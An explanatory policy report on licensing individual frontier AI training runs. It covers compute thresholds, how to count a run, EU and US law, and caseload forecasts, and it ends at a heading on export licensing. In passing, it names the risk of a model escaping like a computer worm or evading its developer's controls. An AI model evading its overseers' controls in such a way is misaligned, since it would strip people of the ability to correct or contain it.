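# Government Licensing of Individual Frontier AI Training Runs: Whether It Could Be Administered

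## What a license for a training run would be

A training license is government permission that an AI developer would need before starting a particular training run. A training run is one planned use of a computing cluster to create or substantially change an AI model. Researchers, campaign groups and members of the US Congress have proposed versions of this license since 2023. As of November 2026, no country appears to require one.

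An agency that issued such licenses would have to work out how many applications to expect, how much work each would take, how long developers would wait and how many officials it would need. The closest working comparison is export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, already decides tens of thousands of applications a year to export goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. A training license would differ in that the developer would be applying to create something whose properties nobody can yet measure, while an exporter's product usually already exists.

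### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The parameters start out random. The developer feeds the model text and other data, much of it from the internet, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This first large run on general data, called pre-training, uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

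After pre-training, a model can continue a passage of text but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. This includes training on examples of good answers, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers then test the model for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as helping design weapons, before releasing it. Some keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model through a website or programming interface, so they can still repair or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them.

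In practice the steps overlap. A developer may test a model halfway through training, return to post-training after a bad result, or train a year-old model again. It isn't obvious how many "runs" went into one product.

Laws that single out the largest models often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second (about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed), would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months.

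A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It suits an administrator because the developer can calculate the amount before the run starts, from the number of chips and the days planned, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. But the measure is crude, because high-quality data and new algorithms can also bring a model to the frontier, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They also conceded that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulation. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips get cheaper. Lawmakers could instead set a frontier-relative threshold, defined as a fraction of the largest training run so far, which would rise as the largest runs grew.

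### Four duties a government can impose

A government can step in when a company assembles the chips, before a training run starts, once the model is finished, or after its release. The amount of work for officials depends on what the law requires at that stage.

Notification is the lightest requirement. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission when the cumulative training computation of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The notice is due within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can ask for documents or evaluate the model. The provider does not have to wait for the Commission's consent to train.

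In a pre-release review, officials test or approve a finished model before the developer offers it to users. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), which Senator Mark Warner unveiled in July 2026, contains a mild version. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would share guidance on security threats, but developers would not have to follow it, and release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests. A stricter law could require developers to wait for an official decision before release.

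A developer license is issued to a company or a site and covers many runs within stated limits, with no separate decision on each. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned policy memo, describes a similar license. Anyone who gathered a critical mass of advanced AI chips (the memo's example is more than 1,000) would need one. To get it, they would have to show sufficient cybersecurity and commit to monitoring the chips and reporting any large training run.

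Under a training license, the government approves or refuses each run before it begins. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on the most powerful AI, proposes requiring this license for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as one of three licenses in a tiered system.

Under a training license, the licensing office's caseload depends on the number of runs, and each undecided application holds up an expensive cluster, or at least the plans for it. The caseload for a developer license depends instead on the number of companies or sites, and the office can put much of its effort into inspections.

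### Who has proposed training licenses, and why

The unsigned memo is the most detailed of the early proposals. It is also undated, but it was very probably written between April and July 2023. It cites a paper from that April and describes LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful model, which was true only until Meta released Llama 2 in July. ChatGPT's success had brought AI regulation to Washington's attention in the first half of that year.

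*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* proposes three layers of licenses, covering hardware, the creation of powerful models, and their "proliferation", meaning their spread to other people. The example threshold for the creation layer is 10^27 "bit operations", which the memo places just beyond the largest training runs of the time, at a cost of more than $10 million. The memo does not define this unit, which is different from FLOP. US export rules for chips multiply the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. By that convention, the threshold would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for 16-bit arithmetic.

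To obtain the creation license, a developer would have to certify that its training methods reduce the chance that the model will reveal classified nuclear weapons information, design biological or cyber weapons, or escape like a computer worm. The developer would also need adequate cybersecurity and would have to keep the model isolated until the safety checks were complete. Releasing the model would require another license, granted after an independent evaluation, with easier terms if the developer kept the weights private.

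The main reason to require a license before training is that a finished model is a file, which thieves can steal or insiders can leak, as happened with LLaMA. Whoever obtains it can train it further for harmful purposes. A license required only at release would not prevent the misuse of a copy taken earlier. The hardware layer has a similar purpose, since a developer with undeclared chips could ignore the rule on training. The memo predicted that these requirements would affect only a small number of chip owners and users. It proposed that one agency handle every layer, so that expertise could build up in one place, and estimated that full implementation would take about two years.

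Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative. Their paper has 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. They argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, that developers struggle to stop the misuse of a widely used model, and that models can spread quickly. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. One option they gave was "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI", which makes a development license a possible addition to a deployment license. Another was a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes violations. They described risk assessment before training as a nascent practice that needed more work. A licensing officer would have to rely on such assessments, so the office's ability to function would depend a good deal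 on how well developed they are.

The bill in Congress that comes closest to this idea is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get final approval before public deployment. That sounds like notification followed by a binding pre-release review. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) instead describes a permitting process that gives laboratories credentials to work on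 "advanced" AI, a category the department's secretary could redefine as the technology changes. That would be closer to a developer license. Whether each run needed its own decision would probably depend on the department's future rules.

### The case for acting at release

Several recent proposals would let the government intervene when a model is released or later. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a narrower draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk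 of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The News International noted that these bars are high and that the company that drafted them would be subject to the law.

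The argument for this position is serious, regardless of who makes it. Officials can examine only a plan before training, but afterwards they can test the model itself. If dangerous abilities arise as unpredictably as Anderljung and colleagues maintain, a forecast written before the run is weak evidence about its outcome, and a cautious official could use it to refuse almost any run. The unsigned memo concedes that reviews before training will sometimes miss dangers, which is why its plan includes another license before release.

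The memo also concedes that a compute threshold does not catch someone who adapts an existing model to a harmful purpose, because fine-tuning needs far less computation than the original run. A developer might also split its training into segments that each stay below the threshold. Supporters of release controls can cite both weaknesses. But the memo argues that because nobody can police thousands of small modifications, the government has to assess the large model before it is trained and again before it spreads.

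A review of the finished model rests on better evidence than a decision made before training. It comes soon enough if most of the harm requires outside users, but not if a model can do serious damage while still inside the company, through theft or its own actions. That risk does not by itself require a decision on every run. Security rules under a developer license would also protect weights from theft, and the agency would have far fewer decisions to make.

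### The law in late 2026

The EU's notification duty, which has applied since August 2025, is the closest thing to a training license now in force in a major jurisdiction, but it falls well short of one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and filings for certain services open to the public, not for training runs. In the United States, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) found no single, comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

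The federal government's arrangement is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies may hand over covered models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to King & Spalding. At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review process would work, how a frontier model would be defined, and whether companies could really decline.

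Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models. After a seven-day warning, a developer that withheld a model would risk a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health, and sets no compute threshold. This definition can work for a finished model, which officials can test, but it would work badly for a training license because neither the developer nor the agency could say with confidence before the run whether the law applied.

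An older bill does use a computation threshold, which CongressDocket's bill summary puts at 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) on 29 September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes the scheme as pre-market approval inside the Energy Department, which would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

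None of these bills looked close to passing in autumn 2026. King & Spalding thought Warner's package unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the Sanders–Casar bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections have since changed those odds somewhat. Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support ahead of an incoming Democratic majority, although moderates had not committed. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

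LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a survey of US law built around the same three layers as the unsigned memo, concludes that a president could assemble only a partial licensing system without Congress, some of it open to serious legal challenge, and that a complete one would almost certainly need new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry, but using its power to allocate materials as a way to license training would be unprecedented, and no administration has used that power since the Cold War. Export controls cover non-public software and transfers to foreigners, and in June 2026 they led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. However, they generally exempt published software, and restricting the publication of weights could violate the First Amendment. Emergency economic powers apply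 only to transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Conditions on federal funding bind only the recipients and perhaps their business partners. The Federal Trade Commission would have to proceed case by case under a consumer protection law that is poorly suited to national security.

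## What counts as one training run, and how many applications that makes

The number of applications depends on how lawmakers define a training run. A laboratory that releases two models in a year may have carried out two very large runs or several dozen, depending on whether restarts, later rounds of reinforcement learning and trial runs count separately. Proposals for licensing tend not to address this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could in time pre-approve particular frontier runs, much as they already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He assumes that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. If "a few" means the five to ten large companies on which he thinks governance can concentrate, a worldwide regulator would receive between 5 and 20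 applications a year, though a training run, unlike a rocket launch, has no agreed definition.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

Large runs fail often enough that developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. After a hardware fault they resume from the last checkpoint, and requiring a new application for that would be pointless. Whether to require one is harder to decide when the training itself goes wrong and the developer starts again with different data or settings. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, abandons it 60% of the way through, and begins again from random weights. The finished model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the cluster performed 1.28 × 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the project needs a license only if the discarded work counts. If it does, the developer discovers the need for a license in the middle of the project, while an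 expensive cluster sits idle.

Many training runs never lead to a product. Developers try out new designs or data mixtures at smaller scale before they commit to a full run, and some of these trials are themselves large. The EU's AI Act leaves them out because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion makes sense in a law about products but less sense for a training license, since a model could be worth stealing whether or not the company had planned to sell it.

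Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because one base model can support several generations of products. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and a licensing rule would have to specify whether R1 needed its own license. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, because the known statistical relationship between computation and performance concerns pre-training, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training (about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). They acknowledged that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Their advice was reasonable for 2024, but developers have since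 put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so a rule that ignores post-training would now miss a substantial part of how a frontier model gets its abilities.

California's legislature tried a size limit instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model that someone trained further. Fine-tuning that took more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, and fine-tuning that took less would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. A licensing office could apply this rule before a run starts.

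In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from text or other outputs generated by a large "teacher" model, so the student can become capable with little training of its own. For example, a teacher with a trillion active parameters might generate 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and a student with 30 billion parameters might train on them once. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes about 6. The student's training would therefore take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But generating the data would take 2 × 10^25, so the total is above the threshold if data generation counts. Neither figure includes the computation used to train the teacher, without which the student would be far less capable.

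A developer can also divide the work. If it trains the same weights in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the office can solve the problem by adding up the stages. If it trains several specialized models separately and then merges them, the office has to add up runs that may have looked unrelated when they started. If different companies carry out the stages, no single applicant may know the total.

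### How the European Union counts

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, adds up the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the distillation example, the computation used to generate the student's data would count. The recital's examples do not include the teacher's own training.

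A separate rule determines what counts as a new model, and it depends on who does the further training. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidelines, anything the original provider does after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, even after the model goes on the market. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission describes this as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold.

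Companies that modify another company's model often don't know how much computation the original took. In that case, as the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If two companies modified a model one after the other, each adding 30% of the original computation, then on a plain reading of the rule neither would become the provider of a new model, even though together they had added 60%.

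The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding on providers, and the Commission still expects to assess individual cases. Whether a model is in scope depends on more than computation. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the definition of a general-purpose model, although it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the Commission uses as its first test. Text-to-video models can fall within the definition. A licensing law would need similar exclusions, or the licensing office would have to review applications for weather models.

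The EU's approach of treating years of development as one model works for continuing supervision, because the provider has duties for as long as the model exists. A training license, however, is decided once, in advance. If it covered everything a developer later did to the same model, the office would approve a base model and then have no say over a reinforcement-learning run two years later that changed what the model could do.

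A better unit for licensing would be a training plan with a ceiling on computation. The applicant would state the total computation it intends to spend on one model, including data generation, separately trained parts and work by partners. It could restart training as often as it liked within that total. It would apply again before exceeding the ceiling, or before starting another round of training above a set size, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations in the California bill. Developers would ask for generous ceilings, and the office would have to decide how much to allow. Experiments need an explicit rule, because a plan for one product does not obviously cover the trial runs that came before it.

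### How much computation goes to experiments

The best public evidence on experiments comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It estimated that OpenAI used around $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

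This is an outside estimate. Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses and estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Those estimates exclude what developers call "derisking runs", the experimental runs that prepare for the final one. In September 2026 Epoch AI noted the same pattern at other AI laboratories. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers experiment first because they want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they spend heavily on a long run.

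The share of spending doesn't show how many runs there were, however. The other $4.5 billion could have paid for thousands of trials too small to reach any threshold, or for a few dozen very large ones. Assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the money would have bought at most 32 of them. The true number was probably close to zero, since Epoch estimates that even GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But budgets have grown greatly since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including the cost of serving its users. A trial run at a tenth of the scale of a future flagship could easily exceed 10^26 FLOP.

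### Two forecasts of the number of models

In spring 2025, two groups published forecasts of how many models would exceed various thresholds. Both forecasts count models rather than runs, so neither gives the number of applications directly.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) first projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one analyst's estimate of 3.4 and the 6.3 they found in historical training data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training computation.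 They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. These are worldwide totals of every model released up to that date, so a licensing office would not receive 81 applications in 2028 alone. The median number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows by 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

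"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts how many new models each year will use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. The median stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest run instead. Epoch estimated that run's compute by multiplying the expected investment in the largest cluster by hardware performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then projected the number of notable models each year and spread them over sizes below the largest run, using the distribution since 2010. In the median scenario, about 30 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, about 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. These figures are also cumulative and worldwide.

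Epoch also worked out two more extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, investment levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction, and only three models a year come near the largest run. About 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and developers worldwide train at the frontier, which gives about 80 models by 2027 and 528 by 2030. Epoch considers both to be plausible extremes. The 2030 estimates differ almost ninefold because investment and competition are uncertain, and refining the legal definition would not remove that uncertainty.

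Epoch counts only models that involve a new training run above the threshold. It does not count post-trained versions separately, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. Epoch's researchers chose this rule partly because the many post-trained variants are difficult to track, and they warn that some could be significant. Kumar and Manning likewise leave out adaptations by other companies. Both forecasts would therefore be too low for a law that covered large post-training runs.

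The two forecasts are also not fully independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. The database includes only publicly known models, and its coverage is good near the frontier but poor far below it. Both forecasts will therefore increasingly undercount models above a fixed threshold as the frontier moves further beyond that threshold. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020–2023, and all observed values fell within their 90% intervals. But they had used data from those same years to build the model, so this check is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

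The actual count is hard to compare with either forecast. Epoch AI's latest published list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and its newest entries date from mid-2025. Another 22 models might belong on it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Grok 4 brings the known total above 10^26 to three. In September 2026, Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

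Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10^25 and 7 above 10^26. Epoch forecast about 10 above 10^26 by the start of 2026. The known totals are lower, but they are weak evidence against the forecasts, because the list is more than a year old and developers now publish fewer details of their training. Where they publish nothing, Epoch often infers the computation from test scores. When it tried this on models whose true figures it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An office planning its staff in late 2026 would have to start from estimates this rough, at least until developers began to file their own figures.

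### From forecasts to yearly applications in the United States

To turn cumulative, worldwide counts of models into yearly US applications, take the number of new base models in a year, keep the American share, and multiply by the number of licensable runs behind each one:

A = N × u × (1 + p + e)

Here A is the number of applications, N the number of new base models worldwide, u the American share, p the number of large post-training runs for each base model, and e the number of large experiments for each. The example below uses 2027, the next full year that both forecasts cover, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It rests on these assumptions:

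- N is 23 according to Kumar and Manning, whose median total rises from 24 to 47 during 2027, and about 50 according to Epoch, whose total rises from 30 to 80. The difference between two medians is only an approximation of the yearly number.
- u is 80%. US companies developed 26 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, or 79%. The example assumes that the law covers those companies wherever they train, and nobody else.
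- p is 2, counting only post-training above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. No published statistic supports this number. It has a rough precedent in OpenAI's o1 and o3, two reasoning models that Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.
- e is 1.8. This takes Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which implies nine times as much computation outside the final runs as in them. It then assumes that a tenth of that goes to experiments above the threshold, and that these experiments are on average half the size of a final run (9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). Both of these last fractions are guesses.
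- Developers apply in the year they release the model, and the law does not change their behavior. In practice they would apply months earlier, and some would shrink a run to stay under the threshold.

The last column of the table applies the same multipliers to Kumar and Manning's forecast that 16 models in 2027 will be within a factor of ten of the largest run.

| What needs a license | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
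|---|---|---|---|
| New base models only | 18 | 40 | 13 |
| Base models and large post-training runs | 55 | 120 | 38 |
| Every run above the threshold, including experiments | 88 | 192 | 61 |

For a given forecast, the counting rule changes the number of applications almost fivefold, which is more than the roughly twofold change from the choice of forecast. An office that planned for 18 applications based on a count of base models could receive 88 if the statute covered "any training run".

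The figure for experiments is the least reliable. If experiments above the threshold used a third of the computation outside final runs, instead of a tenth, e would be 6 and the bottom-row totals for the two fixed-threshold forecasts would rise to about 166 and 360. Epoch's scenarios widen the range further. From 2027 to 2029, an average of 17 models a year are added worldwide in its conservative scenario and about 149 in its aggressive one. With the same American share, that is 14 or 119 applications a year for base models alone.

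All of these numbers are tiny next to the export caseload at BIS. The applications would also come from a small group of companies, which the office would get to know well. Belfield's assumption of one or two runs a year looks about right for new base models under a frontier-relative threshold, but it is too low for any law that also covers post-training or experiments.

### A fixed threshold or a moving one

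A fixed threshold is easy to write and obey, but the caseload under it grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be a tenth the size of the new largest run after about 17 months, and a hundredth after less than three years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of American base models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 18 in 2027 to 27 in 2028. Epoch's median implies an average of about 62 a year in 2028 and 2029. An office that started with enough reviewers would soon need more unless lawmakers raised the threshold.

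A frontier-relative threshold is supposed to prevent this, and the main evidence that it would is Kumar and Manning's forecast of a stable 14 to 16 models a year. But that stability comes largely from how they built the forecast. They assume that models within a factor of ten of the largest run keep receiving about the same share of all training computation, and they measure every model's size against that largest run, so the forecast number of models near the frontier changes little. The historical counts were much less steady: 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, their method gives a median of 31. The largest model released that year, GPT-4o, was a little smaller than the previous year's Gemini Ultra, and the caseload jumps when the frontier stops advancing because competitors catch up.

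In Epoch's scenarios, similarly, 3 to 56 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, with 11 in the median case. A frontier-relative threshold would probably stop the caseload from growing every year, but the office would still need spare capacity for years with unusually many applications. Lawmakers could reduce the number by setting the threshold closer to the largest run. Kumar and Manning's median is 6 to 8 models a year within a factor of about three of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30.

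The opposite problem arises when one company trains a much larger model than anyone else has. Before Grok-3, the largest model with a numerical estimate on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates, 19 are below that higher threshold, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their developers could have trained them again without a license, even though the models were no safer than before.

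The central weakness of a relative threshold is that it can rise above models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon in 2025, it could still do so in 2028, when the threshold might be many times higher. As Kumar and Manning point out, the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. Better algorithms add to the problem. Epoch cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. If the threshold also rises fivefold a year, both changes let developers train more capable models without permission. Heim and Koessler therefore see an argument for lowering thresholds over time, although they also see reasons to raise them, such as evidence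 that models of a certain size pose little risk, or the growing burden on smaller developers.

The largest run need not produce the best model, either. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If its rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is correct, GPT-5 could well have been below a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's training computation. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite the amount of data used to train it. A relative threshold could therefore have exempted one of the leading models of its time, and it would miss distilled models even more often.

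Setting a new threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Public estimates have become unreliable, and Grok 4 may hold the record only because other companies have stopped disclosing their figures. A licensing office would learn the size of American runs from the applications, but it would have to guess the size of Chinese ones. Announcing the new threshold would also reveal to competitors roughly how much computation the leading company had used.

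An office with limited staff would probably do best to use both a fixed and a relative threshold. Developers would notify the office of every run above a fixed line such as 10^26 FLOP and meet basic security requirements, while only runs near the frontier would need an individual decision. Officials could still require one for a smaller run that worried them. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that sets the relative line for three months at a time, using the largest model at the start of the period. For a license, each project would also have to keep the line in force on the day it applied. Otherwise a competitor's announcement could change a developer's legal obligations halfway through a run.

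## How an export license application is processed

Even with a settled definition of a training run, a licensing office would need a procedure for taking each application from filing to decision. BIS has used much the same procedure for export licenses since 1996. President Clinton established it in *Executive Order 12981* (1995), and BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, Part 750 of the US export regulations, contains the detailed rules.

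Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a precision machine tool to an aircraft-parts company abroad. The buyer plans to cut engine parts with it, but it could also shape components for nuclear weapons.

### Exports that need no application

The manufacturer first works out whether it needs a license. BIS publishes a control list that gives each sensitive type of item a classification number. Whether an item needs a license depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A company that is unsure how to classify its product can ask BIS, which has 14 calendar days to answer. The company can also request an advisory opinion, which BIS must give within 30 days.

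Much ordinary trade needs no license. For example, a chip going to an allied country needs one only if it could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, according to an unnamed source in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

License exceptions further reduce the number of applications by letting companies export items that would otherwise need a license, provided the shipment meets published conditions. There are exceptions for temporary exports and for some software and technology. In most cases the exporter decides for itself whether it qualifies, keeps records and risks a penalty if it is wrong. A few exceptions involve officials. For example, one exception to the advanced-chip rules allows semiconductor exports to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo only after a BIS review, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

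BIS can also approve a foreign buyer in advance as a "validated end user", which lets exporters ship approved items to that buyer without separate licenses. BIS has 30 days to decide on a request for this status. In September 2025 it revoked these authorizations in China, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 notes that equipment for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there now needs licenses. Such changes affect how many shipments need licenses even when companies are selling the same things.

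### The application and the first nine days

The machine tool doesn't qualify for an exception, so the manufacturer applies for a license. The application describes the tool, the quantity and value, every party to the sale and the intended use, and the manufacturer attaches letters of explanation and supporting documents. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the licensing section that follows it, the applicant must also give officials the information they need to judge the effect on the US defense industry, and BIS may not charge a fee. If the manufacturer lies or conceals a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

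The 90-day period starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. If the application is too incomplete to register and BIS cannot reach the applicant, BIS returns it without starting the period.

BIS then begins its first review. A licensing officer checks the classification, asks for anything missing, and considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days, BIS must return the application if no license is needed, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments.

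The regulation favors decisions without referral "to the maximum extent possible", but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have the right to review any application. They can waive this right for types of cases that don't interest them, and BIS then decides those cases alone.

### Thirty days for other departments

BIS sends the machine tool application to all three departments at once. Defense considers whether the sale would strengthen a foreign military, Energy considers whether the tool could serve a nuclear weapons program, and State considers how the sale fits US foreign policy. The departments can discuss the application in a specialist group. State chairs separate groups for nuclear exports, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft.

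Each department has 10 days to tell BIS what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department sends no adequate recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. This rule stops a department from blocking an export by doing nothing, but it does not entitle the exporter to a license, because BIS still has to decide.

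In practice, the departments do not always see the same information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that BIS handles applications in an unclassified system while the other departments review them in a classified one. BIS keeps its reports on the trustworthiness of foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which few officials at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO they did not always know when a report existed. Officials also admitted that they sometimes recommend denial only to trigger the dispute procedure, which requires everyone to share more information. They acknowledged that this wastes staff time and lengthens the review.

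### When the departments disagree

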